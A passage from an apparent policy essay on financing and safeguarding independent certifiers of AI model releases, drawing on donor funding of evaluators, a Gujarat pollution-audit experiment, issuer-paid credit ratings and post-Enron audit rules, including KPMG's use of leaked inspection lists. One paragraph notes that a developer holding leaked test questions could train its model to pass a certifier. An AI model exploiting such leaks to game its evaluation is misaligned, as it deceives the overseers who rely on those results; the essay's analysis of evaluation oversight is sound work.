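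It also isn't obvious which way donors would push. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, notes that many evaluators share funders with the policy groups that campaign for evaluations, so those groups are in effect lobbying for the evaluators' income. Alarming findings attract attention, and Leicht thinks they can suit developers too, because a frightening model sounds like a capable one. A donor who fears a catastrophe and a donor who owns part of a closed developer might both want an open-weight release delayed, while developers' fees would mostly push towards approval. Taking both kinds of income wouldn't make a certifier neutral, because nobody can make sure that the two pressures are equal.

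Leicht would prefer evaluators to be ordinary for-profit firms with no mission, hired by government institutes or civil society groups that have no stake in the evaluation business. These firms would still want repeat business, but their clients would not be selling AI models.

Donors can also leave without giving a reason. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites the tax filings of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, as an example. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop may just reflect the timing of a large grant, and Redwood had savings. But an evaluator with finances like these would have good reason to care what its main donor thought of its last report.

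### Public money

Government evaluators don't have to please a developer or a donor to keep their funding. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, which the UK government has built since November 2023. The team is only financially independent of the companies, because it too needs developers to provide unreleased models.

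*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes publicly funded evaluation institutes that are insulated, by design and by law, from the interests of the organisations they evaluate. It compares them to the institutes that maintain a country's measurement standards, and says they should recruit top specialists and pay them properly. Legal protection from companies would not by itself protect an institute from the government that funds it, because ministers could still close it, redirect it or cut its budget. To protect it from ministers too, a legislature would need measures such as fixing the budget for several years and limiting the grounds on which a minister could dismiss the director.

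Public money also goes to private evaluators. METR receives some from the AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. This makes METR less reliant on philanthropists, but a government that pays several evaluators has influence over all of them.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has tested these arrangements against each other on the same AI models. The best evidence on whether payment matters comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator.

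From 1996, Gujarat required its most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

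The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
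- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups.

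| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' compliance rate minus the back-check rate | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Dust and soot readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust and soot, but 59% of back-check readings exceeded it. A plant that barely passed was less likely to attract the regulator's attention than one with a suspiciously clean record.

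The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors joining it can't fully explain the drop, because 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system, so firms reported differently depending on who had hired them. Some false reporting continued under the new system, as the dust and soot figures show.

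About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11 standard deviations.

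The share of readings within the legal limit barely moved, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues think this reflects how the regulator punished violations. It rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but it took or threatened such steps in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour where they led to serious penalties, so accurate evaluations of AI models would presumably do little for safety if nobody had the power to stop a release.

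### What cannot be separated

Plants under the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If plants still choose their auditors, they can shop for a lenient one even when a central pool pays, and a reputation for leniency still brings in work even when somebody checks the readings. Without checks, auditors might simply keep any higher pay or pass it back to the plant.

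The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is separate evidence for its effect. When it began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This part of the comparison wasn't randomised, so something else might have changed at the same moment. The researchers also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise back-check.

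The experiment supports the reforms as a package, so a reformer who copies only the central payment can't count on an 80% reduction. Several parts of the package would be hard to copy for readiness. In Gujarat an engineering college could repeat an auditor's measurement ten days later. Another team could similarly repeat a hacking test on an AI model, but nobody can check whether hospitals will install patches in time by repeating a measurement. A certifier that ruled on five models a year would also face only one back-check a year at Gujarat's rate, which is far too little to base anyone's pay on. Random assignment needs a choice of auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while AI has a handful of evaluators, some of which specialise in a single risk. Where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year,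 which would probably suit embedded evaluators.

Another difference is that Gujarat's auditors seem to have made numbers up, whereas Moore and colleagues worry about auditors who believe their own slanted opinions. An auditor who doesn't depend on the client has less reason to do either, and a back-check can catch an honest mistake as easily as a lie. But the experiment tested these measures mainly on fabrication, so they could well have less effect on sincere bias.

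### Pooling the developers' money

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes paying AI evaluators from a central fund. Developers would put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. For the top companies, which the paper describes as spending $19–100 billion, this comes to roughly $10–50 million each. Anthropic's planned investment in embedded evaluation averages at least $200 million a year, so the fund would be modest by current standards. The fund, not the developer, would select and pay the evaluators. It would also rotate them off a company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

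Tlaie is a fellow at SaferAI, which could receive money from the fund. This is the kind of interest the plan is meant to control, though it is no reason to dismiss the plan.

Koivula and Tlaie want the industry's Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then administer the fund, with input from industry and civil society. Because the Forum would start the fund without running it, the objection that the industry would be running its own oversight is wrong in its simplest form.

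The companies would keep other kinds of influence, though. They would help write the rules on who counts as an independent evaluator and which methods are acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessment describes it mainly as a way to confirm developers' evaluations and build confidence in their safety claims. Evaluators who followed that description might check a developer's conclusions carefully but never look for risks the developer hadn't considered. Contributions would also be voluntary unless a law required them, so a company that disliked an evaluator could threaten to stop contributing.

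Like the Gujarat system, the plan has central payment and does not let the company choose its evaluator. But it has no random assignment, independent repetition of the results or reward for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie want a second person to review each assessment, but that is a weaker check than a surprise measurement by a rival organisation.

Open-weight models create a problem that the plan doesn't address. Suppose that a closed developer spends $100 billion and an open-weight developer spends $1 billion. They would pay $50 million and $500,000, so 99% of the money would come from a company that gains if its rival's release is late. With pooled funding, a certifier would no longer depend on the developer whose model it was judging, but it would depend on that developer's competitors. A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving in protest, but it wouldn't change who contributed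 the most. The fund would have to choose certifiers by lot or leave the choice to people the contributors had no part in appointing.

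## Credit rating: what happens when the issuer pays

The new Illinois law has AI developers hire their own auditors. Borrowers have hired their own credit raters for about fifty years, long enough for researchers to have measured the effect on the ratings.

A credit rating is a letter grade that expresses an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades from AAA, the safest, down to BBB− are investment grade, and lower grades are speculative. The issuer is the company or government that borrows by selling bonds.

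### How issuers came to pay

John Moody published the first letter grades for corporate securities in 1909, in a book that covered most listed railroad bonds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) notes that his grades had no regulatory force and mostly reflected public information. The grades still moved prices. When Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, investors began to demand a higher return for holding it. His income came from readers, who would have had no reason to buy the book if the grades were useless.

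Regulators later wrote ratings into their rules. In 1936 they barred US banks from holding bonds classed as speculative in the rating manuals. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, began using ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies to decide how much capital brokers needed. In a 2024 version of their paper, Bernstein and colleagues argue that a modern rating could move prices even if it contained no information, because it determines who may buy the bond.

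The agencies began charging issuers for ratings just as the grades were gaining legal value. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). The usual explanation is that photocopiers let investors share the rating manuals for free, while the collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made issuers keen to prove that they were sound.

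For four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors. Jiang and colleagues (2012) compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's rating of the same bond, so differences between issuers couldn't distort the comparison. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

The increase was limited to bonds where S&P had more reason to be generous, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer was less creditworthy. If S&P had become more optimistic about all companies, its other ratings should have risen too. But the comparison doesn't show which ratings were right, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid.

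Investors can also benefit from a slanted rating. A fund about to buy a bond gets a better return if a low rating pushes the price down. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found an upward bias at Egan-Jones, a small US agency that tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. These upgrades helped investors hold risky bonds without setting aside the capital that the rules would otherwise require. Fazeli attributes the bias to rules that rely on ratings, regardless of who pays for the ratings.

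### Shopping for the kindest rating

An issuer that pays for a rating can also choose which agency provides it, and this choice became very valuable with structured products such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and divides the income into layers called tranches. The top tranche gets paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even if much of the pool is risky. A larger AAA tranche usually means more profit for the bank, and the agency's judgement determines how large that tranche can be.

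Rating shopping works like this:

1. The bank sends details of the pool to several agencies before hiring any of them.
2. Each agency analyses the pool and indicates how large an AAA tranche it would accept.
3. The bank hires the agency with the most generous answer, or two of them if investors expect two ratings.
4. The hired agency publishes its rating and collects the full fee. Investors don't see what the others thought.

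Choosing the highest estimate inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's estimate of the size of the safe tranche is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The highest of two estimates is too high by 0.56σ on average, the highest of three by 0.85σ, and the highest of five by 1.16σ. Investors who know that the bank paid can't correct for this properly unless they also know how many agencies it asked.

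An agency that loses business to a more lenient competitor can also relax its own standards to match, which is called catering. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with only one AAA rating. If banks had only been shopping for ratings, the tranches with two should have been safer, since a single rating might mean that the other agency had objected. An agency was also more likely to give a more generous rating than its own model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. A second rating adds little protection if each agency adjusts its ratings to keep up with the other.

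### What one agency did with its discretion

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the AAA tranche that a top agency's main model supported with the tranche the agency approved, across 916 CDOs. The agency frequently approved a larger tranche, and these upward adjustments grew over time.

Analysts sometimes have good reasons to depart from a model, such as an experienced manager or unusually strong legal protections. Griffin and Tang found that the likely reasons explained little of the adjustments. The adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA tranche, as one would expect if the agency were working back from the size the bank wanted. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, so the analysts do not seem to have known anything important that was left out of the model. Before April 2007, 91.2%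 of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of the same agency that had different financial incentives. They found that the division that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department that monitored them afterwards. If the ratings division had followed the surveillance department's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key test. The yields on new CDOs did not reflect the difference, so investors evidently didn't notice it.

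None of this proves that analysts knowingly lied. They may have sincerely believed in their adjustments, as Moore and colleagues would expect of people with a stake in the answer. The episode is worrying for AI because the analysts at least started from a model, whereas a readiness certifier would have no accepted model of society's defences. Its verdict would consist mostly of the kind of judgement the agency used for its adjustments.

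### More agencies, worse ratings

For decades, lawmakers and regulators hoped that competition would improve ratings. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this using the growth of Fitch into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Fitch gained market share at different rates in different industries, so Becker and Milbourn could compare Moody's and S&P's ratings where Fitch was strong with those where it was weak.

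As Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. Safer companies could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings became less informative. Fitch's growth wasn't random, so something else in the industries where it grew may have contributed to these changes.

Competition may do less harm in the rating of government debt. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports a weaker tendency there to inflate ratings to win market share. Government debt attracts a lot of independent analysis, and a single country's fee is small compared with the embarrassment of missing its default. By contrast, banks selling CDOs paid agencies a steady stream of large fees to rate products that few outsiders could analyse.

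### When reputation is enough

The main defence of issuer-pays is that issuers have no reason to buy an agency's grades if investors stop trusting them, so an agency with decades of profits ahead of it would be foolish to risk those profits for one fee. The limited increase that Jiang and colleagues found at S&P is consistent with this, since S&P didn't inflate every rating.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, goes further and argues that the issuer-pays model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage securities and CDOs of the 2008 crisis, products with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That is a fair point about ranking, but ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high. A readiness certifier would have to say yes or no, so ranking models correctly would not help if its standard for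 approval were too low.

The approval threshold from the earlier model of a certifier's incentives, 1 − f/(d·r), shows how competition weakens reputation. For a rating agency, f is the business it gains by approving, d is the chance that someone traces a failure to it, and most of r is the future profit it would then lose. With f = 1, d = 0.2 and r = 50, the threshold is 0.9, the right one for the public in that example. If a new competitor halves the agency's future profits, r falls to 25 and the threshold drops to 0.8. Refusing also loses the agency more business, because the client can now go elsewhere. If that doubles f, the threshold falls to 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, but both effects lower the threshold even if nobody at the agency becomes less honest.

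Reputation also works poorly when failures are slow to appear. Investors can check an agency's corporate bond grades against a long record of defaults, but most CDOs were too new to have one. Reputation matters even less when ratings have legal force, since an investor who needs an AAA rating to satisfy a regulator may buy the bond without believing the grade. And if all the large agencies make the same mistake, customers have no better agency to switch to. Moody's, S&P and Fitch kept most of the market after the crisis. According to an SEC staff report (2025), they had 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94% at the end of 2023, though their share fell further in asset-backed securities, to 67%.

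### What the reforms changed

Congress gave the SEC power to register and oversee rating agencies in 2006, partly to encourage competition. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added annual inspections and stricter rules on conflicts of interest. It also required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, although state insurance regulators still use ratings to set capital requirements.

The law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC inspectors can therefore object if a rating agency ignores its own method, but not if the method is too lenient. The SEC staff stress that registration is not a seal of approval. Even so, insurance regulators have accepted ratings from any registered agency without a further test, and their association worries that this may amount to "blind reliance".

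In the inspections that ended in September 2024, staff found apparent violations at eight of the ten registered agencies. They considered three serious enough to threaten the quality or objectivity of ratings:

- At a large agency, an analyst voted on the rating of an issuer whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself and eventually dismissed the analyst.
- A medium-sized agency failed to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower for about five years, even though several committees reviewed the rating.
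- At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action. The agency then hurriedly called a rating committee. It denied that the employee had tried to influence the ratings, but issued a warning letter.

The last case tested a 2014 rule that bars anyone involved in sales from helping to determine ratings. In 2013, inspectors had found four smaller agencies failing to separate analysis from business (Carrier Management, 2013). The inspections weren't designed to measure a trend, so finding one such case instead of four may not be progress. Even with a formal separation, analysts can still know who pays their employer. At another small agency, staff had found targets that rewarded analysts for producing ratings as fast as possible, regardless of quality. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on credit rating agencies multi-firm review* reports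 that the British regulator found agencies' monitoring of commercial interests and conflicts to be procedural rather than substantive.

The SEC's Rule 17g-5 used data sharing to target rating shopping more directly. A bank that hires an agency to rate a structured product must post the data it gives that agency on a password-protected website, where other registered agencies can use it to publish unsolicited ratings. Few have done so. An unsolicited rating takes work and earns no fee, and a harsh one might put off a future client. Independent second opinions required funding as well as access to the evidence.

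To limit dependence on a single client, the same rule bars an agency from issuing ratings for any client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. Egan-Jones asked for an exemption because it expected an insurance company to exceed the limit in 2025. The SEC (2026) refused in March, noting that it had found the firm in wilful violation of the limit in 2022. In August the SEC also declined to register the firm to rate asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) responded that it expected to be able to address any concerns.

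The SEC had granted earlier requests, exempting Kroll (now KBRA) and Morningstar in 2011 and 2012, when both wanted to move from charging subscribers to charging issuers. Both argued that the limit would stop them from competing with the big agencies. The SEC relaxed this conflict-of-interest rule because it agreed that more competition would serve investors, and it extended each exemption twice.

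Egan-Jones mostly sells private ratings, which go only to the client or selected investors. KBRA, another large provider, says its private ratings follow the same standards and methods as its public ones and differ only in who receives them. That may be true, but outsiders can't check the ratings, and SEC staff think the pressure from rating shopping is worse for ratings that outsiders can't see.

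The most ambitious reform would have taken the choice of agency away from issuers. In 2010 the Senate voted for Al Franken's proposal to have a board with an investor majority assign an agency to rate each new structured product. The final version of Dodd-Frank, in section 939F, only required the SEC to study the idea and let it choose another approach. The SEC reported to Congress in December 2012, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, and held a public discussion the following year, but it never adopted the scheme. Critics had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might take an official assignment as an endorsement. Those objections remain untested, and the Gujarat pollution audits, despite their limits, are still the better evidence for assignment.

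### Letting developers choose their certifier

Suppose a government licenses several private readiness certifiers and lets each developer choose one. Each certifier is honest but has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a release for which society isn't ready. If the certifiers make mistakes independently, a developer that can try three of them has a 27% chance of getting such a release approved, and one that can try five has a 41% chance. Their mistakes would probably overlap, since they would all rely on similar evidence, so the real increase would be smaller. But certifiers that kept losing clients might become more lenient, which would raise the 10% error rate.

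If the law required a certificate, it would be valuable to a developer even if no expert believed it, just as an AAA rating was valuable to a bank. Certifiers would also have less reputation to lose than rating agencies do, because investors can compare thousands of ratings with actual defaults, while a certifier would have issued only a handful of verdicts.

The government could make developers disclose every certifier they approached, including those that turned them down. That would expose formal refusals, but a developer could still sound out certifiers informally before applying. Assigning the certifier would close this gap and keep the advantages of having several certifiers, such as different kinds of expertise and a replacement if one performs badly.

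A limit on income from any one client would be much harder to copy. If each client had to provide less than 10% of a certifier's income, the certifier would need at least eleven paying clients, and few developers make highly capable open-weight models. It could earn other income by certifying less dangerous products or selling consulting, perhaps to the same developers. The government could instead exempt new certifiers until the market grew, as the SEC did for Kroll and Morningstar, but they would then depend most on individual developers while they were still setting their standards.

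## Financial auditing: the rules added after Enron

A certifier that also earned consulting fees from the developers it judged would be much like Arthur Andersen, which both audited Enron and consulted for it. Investors rely on an auditor's published opinion of a company's accounts, but the company pays for that opinion, as issuers do for credit ratings. After Enron collapsed, the US kept this arrangement but added rules. Auditing therefore shows how much other safeguards can achieve when the company being judged still pays.

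### Andersen's two jobs at Enron

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million. A U.S. Senate investigation of Enron's board found that about $25 million of this was for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron and helped design its most complex transactions, so it was checking its own work when it audited them.

The worst of them were four entities called the Raptors, which Enron set up to keep losses on its investments out of its accounts. The Raptors promised to cover those losses but owned little except claims on Enron's own shares, so Enron still carried the risk. Enron used them to hide almost $1 billion of losses in one year. Andersen charged about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors and approved the accounting, but reversed its position in September 2001. Enron soon took a $710 million charge and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2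 billion, and by December it was bankrupt.

Some people at Andersen had seen the problem. Carl Bass belonged to its Professional Standards Group, which advised audit teams on difficult questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes emails in which Bass objected to Enron's use of its own stock to back such deals. But the team that handled the Enron account could overrule the group's advice. Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules* reports testimony that the team did so after Bass and a colleague rejected one of Enron's plans. Enron complained that Bass was too "cynical" about its transactions, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron work.

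Enron's directors said they knew nothing of this. The audit committee, the directors who oversaw the audit, asked Andersen every year whether it was independent and accepted its answer. The committee's former chairman said at a Senate hearing that auditors who admitted to being too close to management "would not last very long".

### Five American rules and a European one

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in July 2002, bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial systems. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the company's audit committee. Auditors now have less of their own work to check and less consulting income to lose, but they can still lose the audit fee, which at Enron was $25 million a year.

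A ban like this would not fully address Accenture's conflict of interest. Accenture is to evaluate Anthropic and also sells services built on Claude, but much of the income from those services comes from customers other than Anthropic. A separate US securities rule fits this case better, since it bars auditors from going into business with the companies they audit.

Enron executives who disliked an auditor could complain and get results. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the audit committee, instead of management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2021), which represents audit firms. The committee's members must be independent of management. This gives power to people who represent the shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. The same arrangement would work less well for open-weight models, because most of the people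 harmed by a misused model would have no connection to the developer, and the developer's independent directors could represent its shareholders well and still want an early release.

The lead partner on an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. The new partner has no past decisions to defend, which matters if Moore and colleagues are right about how auditors gradually come to approve bad accounts. But the new partner works for the same firm and has the same reason to keep the client.

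The Act also has a cooling-off rule, which bars a firm from auditing a company if one of its top finance executives worked on the company's audit for that firm in the previous year. This prevents auditors from checking the accounts of someone who was recently their boss, and makes it harder for an auditor to win a job with a client through a lenient audit. The rule would not have changed much at Enron, because its chief accounting officer had come from Andersen about ten years earlier.

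The fifth measure introduced outside oversight of auditors, who had mostly supervised themselves. A former chairman of the audit firm Price Waterhouse called the old system "extensive, Byzantine, and insufficient", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002). Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and punishes violations. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget.

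None of the five measures gave a specialist like Bass a veto. The Act does require a second partner to approve each audit report, but that partner also works for the firm.

Andersen had audited Enron for about 16 years, but Congress only asked for a study of whether companies should have to change audit firms as well as partners. Since 2016, the European Union has normally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change firms after ten years. National governments can extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it uses two auditors jointly.

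### Which rules made a difference

Most of the American rules arrived together, just after Andersen's collapse had frightened every other audit firm, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Some of the better evidence is about inspection, because certain countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the US and compared those the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries didn't refuse at random, but the result is more convincing because the two groups had not differed before inspections became possible.

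The findings on partner rotation conflict. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) counted how often auditors in China made clients correct their accounts before publication. Corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first. A partner who knows that somebody else will soon read the file has a reason to fix any problems in it. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), who used PCAOB data in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found that US audits did not get worse over a partner's term and gained little from a new partner. Perhaps five years is too short for audits to get much worse.

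Requiring companies to change audit firms, as Italy has since 1975, looks worse. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year. Their successors charged 16% less at first, but later increases more than offset the discount. Reported earnings were also less reliable in a new firm's first three years than afterwards. A new AI evaluator would face a similar learning period, possibly a worse one, because developers' systems change faster than most companies' accounts.

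### How KPMG got the inspectors' lists

The PCAOB keeps secret which audits it will inspect, so that firms can't prepare only those. In its 2013 inspections of KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits (46%), up from 34% the year before. The SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021) describes what the firm's senior staff did next.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. He brought confidential files with him, including that year's list of planned inspections. Sweet later testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from. KPMG could make little use of the list because it had already locked most of the audit files.

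In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, called a friend who had left it for KPMG and read out the next list, which named 13 clients. KPMG had already published its opinions on their accounts, but it still had time to change the files, because firms had 45 days after publishing to finish assembling them. Partners had staff review the files of seven banks on the list and suggest changes, and told colleagues that this was routine work.

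Inspectors then made no criticism of how KPMG had audited banks' general allowance for bad loans, which had long been a weak area. They thought two of the audits were so good that they wanted to find out why. After the leak came out, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found problems with the loan-loss work in six. The two groups of banks may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the leak explained much of the improvement.

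KPMG captured the oversight of auditors without having to win over the PCAOB as an institution. One serving PCAOB employee was enough for the firm to steer the PCAOB's findings. The PCAOB did not catch this itself. Other people at KPMG discovered a third leak in early 2017 and reported it to the firm's leadership before anyone could alter the files.

KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The settlement also covered cheating on internal training exams, where some auditors had lowered the pass mark and passed with less than 25% of their answers correct. After a 2022 appeals court ruling in another case, prosecutors in the criminal cases conceded that they had not proved that the PCAOB's information was "property" under the fraud law (King & Spalding, *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB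 Inspection Leader*, 2023). Courts threw out the convictions, although one defendant had already served eight months in prison (Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*, 2024).

A readiness certifier would have secrets of the same kind, such as unpublished test questions. A developer that obtained these questions could train its model to do well on them, and the certifier might not find out until the weights were public. Lawmakers would also need to make such leaks a specific offence instead of relying on general fraud law.

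### A sudden improvement

The PCAOB published its latest inspection results for the six largest US audit firms in August 2026. The table gives the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
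|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the figures don't describe all audits. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

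In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the latest results. He estimates the odds of a fall from 20% to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000, and thinks the earlier trend pointed to 14–17%. In 2025 the PCAOB published a staff study of the improvement along with the results, but in 2026 it offered no explanation. The reports on the four largest firms are dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. EY improved most, and the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work there. According to Kramer, neither body has said whether the two officials stayed out of decisions about EY.

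He accepts that this is speculation, and some evidence points the other way. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reported that the large firms' preliminary results were already better in 2025, before the present chair took office. It also puts the four firms' combined rate at 12% in 2020, so 8% looks less unusual than it does in a series starting in 2022. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps draft findings and firms' objections confidential. An overseer of AI certifiers could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings its board removed, and why.

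### Who controls the PCAOB

The PCAOB has become much weaker politically. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, but the Senate dropped the measure. The SEC has since replaced most of the board. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such changes are common under a new administration. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY.

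For 2026 the PCAOB cut its budget by 9%, to $362.1 million, and roughly halved its board members' pay (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). Its 2027 budget is $350 million and still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). In August the PCAOB said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

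Logothetis also wants to base inspections on audit firms' own quality-control systems, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. That could be efficient if somebody independent checked those systems, but the PCAOB has proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms bring in an outside expert to evaluate them (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Not every change reduces oversight, since Logothetis also plans a permanent inspection programme for brokers' auditors. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66% of the broker audits inspected in 2025 were faulty.

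This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Policy has moved in a direction that audit firms like, but a government that favours deregulation would have moved it that way without their help. The effect on investors may be similar to that of capture. Compulsory fees protect the PCAOB from any single audit firm but not from the officials who approve its budget.

### An overseer for AI auditors

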